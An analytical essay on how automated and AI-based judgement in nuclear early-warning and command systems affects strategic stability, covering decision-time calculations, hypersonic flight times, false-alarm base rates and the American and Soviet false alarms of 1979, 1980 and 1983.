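# Machine judgement under time pressure and strategic stability

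## What strategic stability is and where machines now judge

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival powers that want to avoid war feel no pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. The idea developed in the United States in the late 1950s, while Washington and Moscow were building nuclear missiles that neither could reliably shoot down. Analysts have usually judged stability by how many weapons each side has and how many would survive an attack. Computers have been used in nuclear warning for nearly as long, and the newer ones do more of the interpreting. Stability may therefore depend partly on whether a machine interprets a situation correctly.

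Two American strategists shaped the idea of strategic stability. In a 1959 essay on surprise attack, Thomas Schelling argued that a balance is stable when neither side could, by striking first, destroy the other's means of striking back. Equal arsenals do not guarantee this. If one side could do so, each government has reason to strike because it suspects that the other, suspecting the same, is about to. Albert Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) dealt with how hard this condition is to meet. A country's bombs have to survive the first attack, and so does someone who can decide to use them and get the order through. Strategists call the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack a second-strike capability. It depends mainly on submarines at sea and missiles on mobile launchers, because they are hard for an attacker to find.

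*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes a stable balance as one in which war remains possible, but only as a deliberate choice by a government that sees no other way to protect its core interests. Stability should prevent three other kinds of war. A pre-emptive war begins when one side believes that an attack is imminent and strikes first. An inadvertent war grows out of steps that neither side meant as the start of a nuclear exchange, such as a conventional raid that happens to blind the other side's warning radars. An accidental war starts from a technical failure, an unauthorised act, or a false alarm (a report of an attack that is not happening). These categories overlap. For example, a leader who orders a launch because of a false alarm acts deliberately and believes that he is answering an attack, but he has started a war by accident.

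The harm a false alarm can do depends on when a state plans to fire. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of American nuclear command, lists the points at which the United States could answer a large attack: once it has unambiguous confirmation, after the first warheads detonate, or after the attack ends. Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before its warheads land, when the only evidence comes from the sensors and their software. American plans contain elements of all these options, and Washington deliberately keeps its rivals uncertain about which it would use.

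### From sensor to weapon

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that a state uses to warn, decide and transmit orders. It has to satisfy what Hays describes as the always/never rule. Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work without that order.

The American warning system is the best documented. Its first indication of a missile attack would probably come from infrared satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars would pick up the missiles later in flight. Crews have long worked from data that software has already processed. In the 1950s the SAGE air-defence network used large computers to process radar data and guide interceptors. BMEWS, a set of missile-warning radars from the same era, filtered cluttered returns automatically because, as Hays notes, the job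 was too difficult for unaided operators. By the 1970s the satellites of the Defense Support Program were using automated recognition to pick missile plumes out of the background.

NORAD, the joint US–Canadian aerospace defence command, then assesses what the signal means and characterises any possible attack. During the Cold War the United States kept this job separate from the command that would carry out a retaliation, partly to lower the risk of an automatic or accidental launch. Before trusting a warning, officers look for confirmation from two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, typically infrared and radar. Software combines data from several sensors into one picture, a process called sensor fusion, and has to distinguish a real launch from decoys, atmospheric effects and alarms induced by a hacker. People have continued to make the final judgement, as in 1983, when the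 Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov rejected a false report of American missiles.

If the warning holds up, a series of conference calls connects the Pentagon's command centre, US Strategic Command (which runs the nuclear forces), the secretary of defense and the president, who alone can order nuclear use. Each call follows a script. The president proves his identity with codes on a card and chooses among plans that staff officers have prepared in advance or adapted to the crisis. Machines provide the secure lines, but people advise the president on the choice, and their advice depends on the information passed up to them.

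The order goes out as a short encrypted message over several radio and satellite paths at once, including very-low-frequency signals that reach submerged submarines. Horowitz notes that once a person starts this process, delivery to the dispersed commanders is automatic. The crews check the message against sealed codes, two people have to act together, and electronic locks on most American warheads prevent arming without the right authorisation. Commanders can recall bombers after take-off, but they cannot recall or stop a land-based missile once it has left its silo.

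The Soviet Union may have gone further with a system called Perimeter. According to most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and send the order by rocket-borne radio. Specialists still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it. With that possible exception, automation has handled much of the detection of attacks and transmission of orders, but little of the work in between, when people assessed what was happening and decided what to do. Newer software could make the most difference at that middle stage.

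### What counts as machine judgement

Machine judgement is a computer's classification, assessment, recommendation or action where a person would otherwise have to interpret the situation. The term is broader than "artificial intelligence", which is useful because, as Horowitz observes, people tend to reserve "AI" for whatever computers cannot yet do. For example, people expected a program that could win at chess to be intelligent, but once one existed they saw it as just a program. Machine judgement also includes the software behind the 1983 alarm, which wrongly classified something as a missile attack without using machine learning.

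The oldest type of system follows fixed rules, long chains of if-then conditions that programmers write out. Messmer (2025) explains in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that the same input leads to the same output every time, so an investigator can replay a mistake and find the rule responsible. The weakness of such a system is that it can fail in cases the programmers did not foresee.

A trained classifier learns patterns from many labelled images or signals, then assigns labels to new data, often with a confidence score. It can learn patterns that nobody could write down as rules, but it is also hard to explain why it assigned a given label. Missile warning is harder still because, as Horowitz and Messmer both point out, there is no large set of real nuclear attacks to train on. Developers have to use simulations or other kinds of crises instead.

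Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, produce text such as summaries of reports, estimates of an adversary's intentions and lists of options. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, judged even the advanced models of that year too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. He worries that their output could reach those decisions indirectly. An analyst outside the nuclear system uses a model to draft an assessment, that assessment feeds into another, and by the time it reaches a president's advisers, nobody remembers that a machine contributed to it.

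Weapons that select their own targets both make a judgement and act on it. When a classifier or a language model makes a judgement, a person can, at least in principle, disagree before anything happens. Whether that is possible with a weapon depends on whether a person must approve each shot (a human "in the loop") or can only stop the machine once it has begun to act (a human "on the loop"). In 2025, Messmer regarded fully autonomous lethal weapons as a fairly remote prospect, though software that helps identify and select targets was already in use.

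### Reliability as part of the balance

Reliability is the probability that a system does what its users require under stated conditions. A nuclear warning system should report every attack and report nothing else, and these two requirements are in tension, much like those of the always/never rule.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that two sensors each miss one attack in 100 and raise a false alarm in one quiet period out of 100, and that their errors are independent. If officers act only when both sensors report an attack, false alarms fall to one quiet period in 10,000, but the pair misses almost two attacks in 100. If they act when either sensor reports one, the pair misses only one attack in 10,000 but raises false alarms in almost two quiet periods out of 100. No rule for combining the two sensors improves both figures at once. These figures also hold only if the errors are independent.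 A common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together, can remove most of the benefit.

The phrase "under stated conditions" is also awkward. Some links in the chain can be tested. Eurasia Review's *Simulated Launch Tests Validate Land-Based U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* describes a September 2026 exercise in which operators aboard a Navy aircraft sent test commands to isolated Minuteman missile sites in Montana, covering everything up to the signal for first-stage ignition. The Air Force runs such tests about twice a year, and together with live firings from California they provide data on whether an order would reach a missile and work. Nobody can run a comparable test of the judgement that an attack is under way, because the relevant condition is a nuclear crisis with an adversary who may be trying to deceive the sensors.

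An unreliable warning system could start a war that nobody wants, which is reason enough to count reliability as a factor in strategic stability, alongside the number and survivability of weapons. Beliefs about reliability also affect stability before anything has gone wrong. If one government believes that its rival's warning software is prone to false alarms and that the rival would launch on warning, it has reason to fear an attack the rival does not intend. That fear is just as strong if the software is in fact excellent.

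Such beliefs are hard to correct because satellites, which can count silos and submarines in port, cannot show how often a program is mistaken. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019), a volume of essays by 14 experts, concluded early that capabilities that lie in software are difficult to evaluate, and that in deterrence what an enemy is thought capable of matters as much as what it can do. Shanahan similarly argues that the mere perception that a state is adopting AI in nuclear command, or is thinking of reducing human oversight, could be destabilising.

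Reliability matters more to some states than to others. A government that trusts its submarines to survive an attack can wait out a doubtful warning, and Horowitz expects such governments to take fewer risks with AI. A state with few weapons and a plan to launch early depends almost entirely on the quality of its warning.

### Whether machines help, and how far they have come

Analysts disagree about whether AI would strengthen or weaken strategic stability. Those who expect it to weaken stability argue that faster conventional war could push governments towards launch on warning, or towards pre-delegation, which gives commanders authority in advance to use force if nobody can reach their superiors. They add that confidence in software could leave fewer officers in place who might catch a mistake. According to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*, Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US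 Strategic Command, also warned in August 2026 that AI in adversaries' hands could speed up targeting in ways that leave less time for decisions and raise the risk of escalation.

The opposing argument is that faster machine judgement can also reduce the danger. If software recognises a launch sooner, or dismisses a false one sooner, the leader has more time to decide. Tired people also make mistakes, and militaries have reasons to go slowly, because they want weapons that work and dislike giving up control of them. Shanahan thinks the risks of faster decisions and less human involvement probably outweigh the benefits. Horowitz thinks both sides may be right at different times. In his view, the danger is greatest early on, when people trust a new system more than its performance justifies, and the problem later is that officers may distrust a system that has become good. He also says there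 is not yet enough evidence to settle the matter.

On the public record, AI seems to play a modest role in nuclear systems today. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes the existing American early-warning systems as semi-automated and says AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. Hays found that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3, although the Missile Defense Agency had experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in clutter. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. That now looks slightly too strong, because the analysts Scharre and Depp (2026), in an interview with the defence site War on the Rocks, mention work on AI for the cybersecurity of NC3. They also say that nuclear uses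 are taking "a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

American officials want more than this. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports Correll's view that the first country to harness AI responsibly for tasks including command and control would gain a "possibly existential advantage". In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, argues that AI belongs throughout NC3, above all in early warning, but should be kept out of the president's decision to use the weapons. The US government promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to that decision. The Air Force and Space Force officials in The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* say more loosely that humans should be in the loop, or at least on it.

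The boundary of a nuclear system is also unclear. Shanahan counts more than 100 separate NC3 systems owned by the US Air Force alone, and many other systems feed into them or could. The AEHF communications satellites hold nuclear certification, the formal proof that a system will perform exactly as intended, but they carry mostly conventional traffic. New constellations of cheaper warning satellites may contribute data without certification, and Hays reports that the Pentagon is deploying them faster than anyone is working out how to certify them. Shanahan thinks AI will almost certainly enter through these neighbouring systems. It would then shape nuclear warnings without appearing on a list of nuclear AI.

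Almost all of this evidence is American, and most of it is what current and former officials have chosen to say. Outsiders know far less about Russia and China. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on the US National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that how each country's military is adopting AI is "obviously a well-kept secret".

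## How many minutes a decision-maker has

A leader who means to fire before an attack lands can use only part of the missile's flight time to decide. Sensors need time to detect the launch, officers to assess it, staff to bring the leader and advisers together, and crews to receive the order and carry it out. Decision time is what remains:

decision time = flight time − detection − assessment − convening − transmission and execution

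The other steps take about as long whatever missile is coming, so they use up a larger share of a short flight. The formula applies only to a state that plans to launch on warning, since one that trusts its submarines to survive can wait until after the missiles land to decide how to respond.

### Ballistic missiles

A ballistic missile's engines burn for a few minutes, and its warhead then coasts unpowered to the target, mostly through space. Gravity determines how long the coasting takes, so better rockets have done little to shorten it since the 1960s. Over 10,000 km, about the distance from China's northern silo fields to the American silos in Montana, the path that needs the least speed starts at 7.2 km per second, peaks about 1,300 km up and takes about 32 minutes. This and the other ballistic times in this section come from the equations of orbital motion for a round, airless Earth,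 and leave out the time under power, which would shift them by a minute or two.

A submarine can fire from much closer. From 2,000 km away, a missile on the path that needs the least launch speed takes about 12 minutes. The attacker can cut this to about 7 minutes by firing at 15 degrees above the horizontal, on a flatter path known as a depressed trajectory. This requires a launch speed of 5.0 km per second instead of 4.1, so a given missile cannot reach as far this way.

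These short times depend on where the submarine is. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) describes a Chinese test in July 2026 in which a missile, apparently a JL-2, flew more than 7,200 km from a submarine into the Pacific. From waters near China, that range covers Alaska and Hawaii but not the continental United States. A missile on the least-speed path takes about 26 minutes to fly that far, so a launch from China's home waters gives the target nearly as much warning as a launch from a silo.

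Detection then uses some of the available time. According to Erickson's (2025) summary of the Pentagon's December 2025 report on the Chinese military, China's Huoyan-1 satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch, and an alert can reach a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars supplement the satellites. The Heritage Foundation, drawing on the same report, adds that China probably launched two more of these satellites in 2024 and early 2025.

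Several outlets have repeated the figures, but they all come from one American assessment of a foreign system. The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows according to Pentagon report* quotes the passage, in which the Pentagon qualifies the claim with "reportedly". The wording also does not specify whether the three to four minutes start at launch or at detection. If they start at detection, the alert could arrive as late as five and a half minutes after launch.

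Governments do not publish a full set of times for the remaining steps. The table below uses the upper Chinese figure of four minutes for detection and alert, and an assumed two minutes for each of the other steps, which would be fast.

| Minutes | Land-based missile, 10,000 km | Submarine missile, 2,000 km | Submarine missile, 2,000 km, depressed trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 32 | 12 | 7 |
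| Detection and alert | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Assessment | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Convening the leader and advisers | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Transmission and execution | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Left for the decision | 22 | 2 | −3 |

The submarine-launched missile's flight is a little over a third as long as the land-based missile's, but it leaves the leader only an eleventh of the time to decide. If each assumed step takes four minutes instead of two, the time to decide is still 16 minutes for the land-based missile but falls to −4 for the submarine-launched one. A negative result means that a leader could not receive the warning, decide and launch before the first warhead lands. The state would then have to rely on weapons that survive the strike or on launch authority that commanders already hold.

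A real attack would also involve more than one deadline. A missile from a nearby submarine might reach the capital well before others reach the silos. The leader could then die with most of the silos' warning time left, and that time would go unused unless someone else had the authority to act.

### Whether hypersonic weapons shorten the warning

A hypersonic boost-glide missile rises on an ordinary rocket booster, re-enters the upper atmosphere and glides unpowered to its target at more than five times the speed of sound. Proponents have claimed that these weapons would "greatly compress decision and response times". Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, checked this claim by simulating a glider based on the HTV-2, an experimental American vehicle. They modelled the glider and a ballistic missile with the same booster, so differences in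 booster would not affect the comparison. Over intercontinental distances, the glider was slower than a ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory.

The cause is air resistance. A glider stays up by generating lift, and lift always brings drag with it. For the HTV-2 the ratio of lift to drag is about 2.6, a value that Acton (2015), in *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons*, estimated from American test-flight data. The lift has to carry whatever part of the vehicle's weight its motion around the curved Earth does not offset. In near-level flight it therefore slows down at a rate of

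deceleration = (g − v²/r) ÷ (L/D)

where g is gravity, v the speed, r the distance from the Earth's centre and L/D the ratio of lift to drag. At 6 km per second, a typical speed at the start of an intercontinental glide, the vehicle loses about 1.6 metres per second every second. At 3 km per second it loses twice that. In Tracy and Wright's simulation, a glider that starts at 6 km per second has lost half its speed after 6,000 km. By the formula, covering that distance takes about 22 minutes. Without drag it would take 17.

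A ballistic warhead covers 6,000 km in about 23 minutes on the least-speed path, the ordinary high arc, or 17 on a depressed path that starts at 15 degrees. Comparisons with gliders are rough because they leave out the boosters and the glider's re-entry. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race* (2021), which relies on the same modelling, states broadly that hypersonic weapons take longer to arrive than existing missiles. That claim is well supported for depressed trajectories, but a glider seems to take about as long as a missile on the high arc, or slightly less. Gliders therefore don't shorten the flight time for a defender who already has to plan for depressed trajectories, though they might shorten it a little for one who expects only high arcs.

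Gliders do shorten the warning from ground radar. The Earth's curvature hides a low object from radar until it is close. A glider of this type that has slowed to 3 km per second flies at a height of roughly 35 km. A radar beside the target would first detect it about 670 km away, a little over four minutes before it arrives. The same radar could detect a ballistic warhead on the 10,000 km path from about 3,600 km away, some 11 minutes before impact. Radars nearer the attacker would give more warning of both, but they would still detect the glider later.

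Warning satellites look down from above, so they can detect the glider's booster just as they detect any other rocket. Friction with the air then heats the glider's surface to thousands of kelvin, and Tracy and Wright calculate that existing warning satellites could follow the infrared glow for most of the flight. A country with such satellites gets its first warning as soon after launch as it would for a ballistic missile. But it loses early confirmation from radar, the second kind of sensor that officers want before they trust a warning. It may also be unsure of the target for longer, since a glider can turn. A country that depends on radar alone loses most of its warning time.

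### Stopping a missile while its engine burns

Some missile defences would leave much less time than any of these attacks. Boost-phase interception means hitting a missile while its engine is still burning, before it can release warheads and decoys. Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, is meant to include interceptors in space for this purpose.

The length of the burn limits the time available. A rocket that has to reach 7.2 km per second, accelerating at an average of three to four times the force of gravity, burns for roughly three to four minutes. Suppose satellites need 90 seconds to detect it, the figure reported for China, and an interceptor travelling at 5 km per second needs another minute to cover 300 km. That leaves 30 to 90 seconds for everything else, including tracking the rocket, working out where it is going and choosing an interceptor. If the interceptor starts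 500 km away, the margin is under a minute at best and may be nothing. Faster detection could add at most 90 seconds.

Nobody could convene a conference call in that time, let alone consult a president. A duty officer might manage to press a button, which would nominally keep a human in the loop, but the officer would have to trust the machine's classification. Any approval that involves real thought has to come earlier, when officials decide which launch areas, flight paths and alert levels permit the system to fire. After that, a person can usefully do little more than watch for an obvious mistake and stop it.

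A mistaken interception is less dangerous than a mistaken nuclear launch, because it destroys a rocket rather than a city. But satellite launchers also produce hot plumes and can resemble missiles in their first minutes of flight. If an American interceptor destroyed a Russian or Chinese satellite launcher during a crisis, that country's government could take it for the start of an attack.

### The 90-second estimate

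A different figure of 90 seconds drew attention on 23 November 2026, when Chris Buckley of the New York Times reported on more than 100 recent Chinese studies of AI and nuclear weapons. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing who had considered how AI might change US nuclear decisions. They wrote that Washington could compress its decision-making process "from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less". In the fuller version in La Nouvelle Tribune (2026), a French-language outlet, they attribute the change to AI "and other technologies".

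The estimate concerns the time Americans would take to reach a decision, not the time a Chinese leader would have to respond, and it does not describe an existing system. UDN's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保*, a Taiwanese report, calls it a hypothetical scenario, and Lautier writes in *IA et nucléaire* that nothing in the coverage demonstrates an American capability of this kind. According to the French technology site Clubic, the change comes before the launch order, in the information that reaches the people deciding. Clubic cites Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, who told Buckley that humans would still make the decision but AI would shape the information behind it.

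Some accounts missed this distinction. *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, presented the estimate as a fall in decision time in nuclear crises generally. It then described China's leaders as having so little time that they would have to launch on warning or risk losing their arsenal. A faster process in Washington cannot by itself shorten the time they have, because an American missile that takes 32 minutes to reach China takes just as long however quickly the president orders the launch.

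China would lose a different kind of warning, the chance to notice unusual activity while American leaders deliberate. If those deliberations last 15 to 30 minutes, Chinese intelligence has at least that long before anything is launched. A 90-second process would remove 13.5 to 28.5 minutes of that time. It would also let the United States act on fleeting information. According to UDN, Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, thinks China fears a rapid strike as soon as one of its weapons leaves its hiding place or starts to move. That fear concerns the survival of Chinese missiles more than the time Chinese leaders would have to think.

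Software might sort sensor data and prepare options within the estimated 90 seconds, but faster computers do little to shorten the conference calls with the president. Cutting those calls to 90 seconds would mean dropping most of the discussion or settling the choice in advance. The sentence that the press quotes does not divide the 90 seconds among these steps, so it is weak evidence of what AI could achieve.

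It is better evidence of what some Chinese military researchers worry about, although La Nouvelle Tribune notes that the investigation contains no official statement from Beijing. According to UDN, China's missile forces are closely watching US Strategic Command, which has said publicly that it wants AI to improve its decisions. Such a fear can influence Chinese planning whether or not the Americans ever get near 90 seconds.

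### Minutes lost, given up and gained

Some of the time pressure on leaders comes from physics, and software cannot relieve it. Flight times, the radar horizon and the length of a rocket's burn change only if the weapons or their positions change. Moving a submarine from 2,000 km to 7,200 km away adds about 14 minutes to its missile's flight, more than all the deductions in the table combined.

Much of the remaining time pressure comes from choices about when to fire. The Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 of its new silos with missiles. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) quotes the Pentagon's judgement that they are "very likely intended to support" an early-warning counterstrike, a posture The Tribune compares to launch on warning. If that is right, China is accepting a deadline of about half an hour that riding out an attack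 would not impose, even though the incoming missiles would be no faster than before. Its leaders may have good reasons, since missiles in fixed silos are easy to target.

A government can also hurry because it expects its rival to. Suppose two states each take 20 minutes to decide on a strike, and one cuts its process to 10. The other may do the same because it fears its missiles will be hit before it can launch them. Neither state then has a lead, and both have half as long to find a mistake.

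Time can be short even when no missile is in flight. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from American and Chinese experts about AI systems that disrupt the networks used to command nuclear weapons, or that start a military cyberattack. The affected government might have only minutes to judge whether its rival was responsible. This limit comes from the fear that missiles will follow, or that the network will soon be unable to carry an order. Either fear could be justified, but a government that knows its forces and communications will survive can take the time to investigate first.

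Faster processing can give a decision-maker more time. The introduction to an academic roundtable, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that many new technologies shorten the time for decisions and increase the flow of data during a crisis, but that surveillance from space can give governments more time to understand events and AI could help them pick out real signals. In the table's first example, software that did the assessment in seconds would raise the leader's time from 22 minutes to nearly 24. The leader could use the extra time to check the warning or call the other side. But military planners could instead use it to schedule an earlier launch, which would leave no one with more time to think than before.

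Faster processing can also add only a limited amount of decision time. In the depressed-trajectory example, detection and alert take four of the seven minutes, and sending and carrying out the order take two. Even if assessment and convening took no time, the leader would have one minute to decide. Weapons that can survive the attack would help the leader far more, because they remove the need to decide before the warheads land.

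## Why less time makes warnings less reliable

An officer with less time can collect less evidence before deciding whether a warning is real, which makes both false alarms and missed attacks more likely. Lowering a warning system's threshold, the signal strength at which it raises an alarm, catches more attacks but produces more false alarms. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), US senators Hart and Goldwater called finding the balance between these mistakes "a continuing problem".

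The right threshold depends on what people will do when the alarm sounds. If a leader thinks that launching on a false alarm would be as bad as failing to launch during a real attack, he should launch only when the attack is more than 50% likely to be real. If he thinks the mistaken launch would be nine times worse, the threshold rises to 90%. Starting a bomber's engines on a false alarm does very little harm, so a much weaker warning can justify it.

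### How often an alarm is real

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very good warning system will mostly produce false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that a real attack comes once in 1,000 years on average, that the system detects 99% of attacks, and that it raises one false alarm a year. In 1,000 years it reports 0.99 real attacks and 1,000 false ones. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore

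0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1%

There is a 99% chance of an alarm if there is an attack, but only a 0.1% chance of an attack if there is an alarm. Even detecting every attack would barely raise the second figure.

In the same example, a second sensor also detects 99% of attacks and works independently, so that it shares only one in 1,000 of the first sensor's false alarms. If officers wait for both sensors, they get about 0.98 correct warnings and one false warning in 1,000 years, so a double alarm is about 50% likely to be real. The pair misses slightly more attacks, about 2% instead of 1%, but a double alarm is 500 times more likely to be real than an alarm from the first sensor alone.

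That gain depends on the two sensors' false alarms being independent. If 10% of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that also triggers the second, the sensors will share 100 false alarms in 1,000 years, plus about one by coincidence. The chance that a double alarm is real then falls to about 1%. A more accurate second sensor would not help much, because only about one of those 101 false alarms is a coincidence.

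This is why American officers want radar to confirm an alarm from the infrared satellites, but radar detects a launch minutes later than the satellites do. A government that has to decide before then has only the first sensor's alarm, which in this example has a 0.1% chance of being real.

### What each look adds

Haste also weakens the evidence from a single sensor. A satellite or radar observes the same object repeatedly, and each look contains some information and some noise. Suppose each look produces a number that averages 0 when nothing is happening and d when missiles are on their way, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The separation d measures how clearly one look distinguishes an attack from a quiet sky. Averaging n independent looks reduces the noise to 1/√n. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the best threshold is halfway between 0 and d, and the chance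 of a mistake is

error = Φ(−d√n ÷ 2)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. With d = 1, sixteen looks give an error of 2.3%. If there is time for only four, the error rises to 15.9%, and with a single look it is 30.9%.

Having less time does even more harm if the designers insist on catching nearly every attack. If they lower the threshold to keep detection at 99%, cutting the number of looks from sixteen to four raises the chance of a false alarm from about 5% to 63% each time the system makes a judgement when there is no attack.

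AI can make up for having fewer looks if it extracts more information from each one. Software that doubled d would get the same 2.3% error from four looks that older software gets from sixteen. Processing more looks in the same time helps much less if the looks share a fault, such as a badly calibrated detector. If a quarter of the noise (measured as variance) is common to every look, four looks give an error of 22.5% and sixteen give 17.9%. Even an unlimited number would leave an error of 15.9%, the same as four independent looks.

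### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

Hart and Goldwater published official counts for 1979 and the first half of 1980. When sensor data needed evaluation, duty officers at the four main command posts held a missile display conference by telephone. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first six months of 1980 the figures were 2,159 and 69. None of those 147 possible threats was an attack.

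A threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Four took place in those 18 months, three because of false reports and one because of a Soviet training launch. The highest level is a missile attack conference, which includes the president, and none had ever taken place. The senators' figures for routine conferences leave out errors that began in computers or communications equipment. NORAD told them such errors might occur two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980.

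On 3 October 1979 a radar detected a rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a missile launched from a submarine. The Pentagon called William Odom, a White House military aide. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, part of a collection of declassified documents, says the experience made him wonder "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

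On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing software that simulated an all-out attack, and the simulated data reached the live warning displays. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the attack appeared at all four command posts. Their agreement did not confirm an attack, because all four had received the same false data. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, NORAD needed three minutes to recognise and correct the error.

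Other warning systems contradicted the November alarm. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, later defense secretary, which describes a call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Brzezinski was about a minute from telephoning the president when Odom told him that the other systems showed no launches. The Archive dates the call to 9 November, though the date is uncertain. Early press reports blamed a wrongly loaded tape. But Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote after a four-month investigation that tests could not reproduce the precise failure, and he left open whether a person or a computer had caused it.

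A faulty chip, worth less than 50 cents, caused the alarms of June 1980. NORAD continuously checked its lines to the other command posts by sending them a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. It was in equipment that prepared messages after the computers had analysed the sensor data, so the false numbers appeared at the other command posts but never on NORAD's own screens.

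The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, gives the timings. On 28 May the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. On 3 June it showed two missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes SAC ordered its crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Six minutes into the incident the display showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and after 12 minutes a screen at the Pentagon began to show 200 missiles. A later display showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific, and SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first false display that day.

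In June, officers had good evidence within minutes that the attack was not real. Hart and Goldwater report that the satellites and radars had detected nothing and that the numbers on the displays followed no logical pattern. The command posts were also receiving different numbers, which helped to expose the false alarm. In November, a false attack had looked convincing because the displays were identical.

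The reason the alarm then lasted so long is less clear. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructs the night from declassified papers. NORAD reported "all clear" three minutes after the first display and assessed the data as false 12 minutes after that, yet nine minutes later the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater describe the conference as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that explanation too generous and thinks the officers followed their checklists and gave too much weight to the display, although they could see that the sensors contradicted it.

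NORAD then ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the false numbers returned. A program installed to catch them failed, and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. Afterwards NORAD changed the format of the test message and added a check that each outgoing message matched the analysis. SAC also changed its rule for alerting the bombers. Its duty officer had previously had to act on any indication of attack. Under most conditions, he would now first compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors, which took a little longer but gave him an independent check.

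Brown also told Carter that he did not want repeated false alarms to make officers ignore a real one. If officers grow sceptical of alarms, the system can miss more attacks even though its software's threshold hasn't changed.

Hart and Goldwater said the United States had not come close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had recognised the error and prevented any irrevocable step. But *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, said the recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Both could be right, since a false alarm can frighten a rival without bringing anyone close to a launch order. The GAO considered the November and June failures preventable, and NORAD built a separate $16 million test facility to keep simulated attacks off the live system. The GAO's later testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment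 System*, reported that false events were still occurring.

In a memorandum from the autumn of 1979 (National Security Archive, 2019), Odom had already argued against firing missiles rapidly on electronic warning, because the warning systems were "just not good enough".

### Sunlight in 1983 and a research rocket in 1995

In the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983, repeated observations shared a fault. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that Soviet radars could give leaders perhaps 15 minutes to decide, and that new satellites added to the warning system in 1983 might extend this to 30. Shortly after midnight, one of the satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, and four more reports followed.

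Forden and colleagues think sunlight was the probable cause. The sun, the satellite and an American missile field in Montana were in line, and high clouds could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor. RFE/RL adds that the program meant to filter out such reflections failed. All five reports came from one satellite, with nearly the same viewing angle and the same sunlight, so the later ones added little independent evidence.

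Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, decided that the alarm was false because it showed only five missiles, and he expected a real American attack to be massive. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. Reflected sunlight could not have fooled the radar, but the radar would have needed several more minutes to detect real missiles. Petrov's reasoning about numbers would also be a poor guide against an enemy who planned to open with a few missiles aimed at the leadership.

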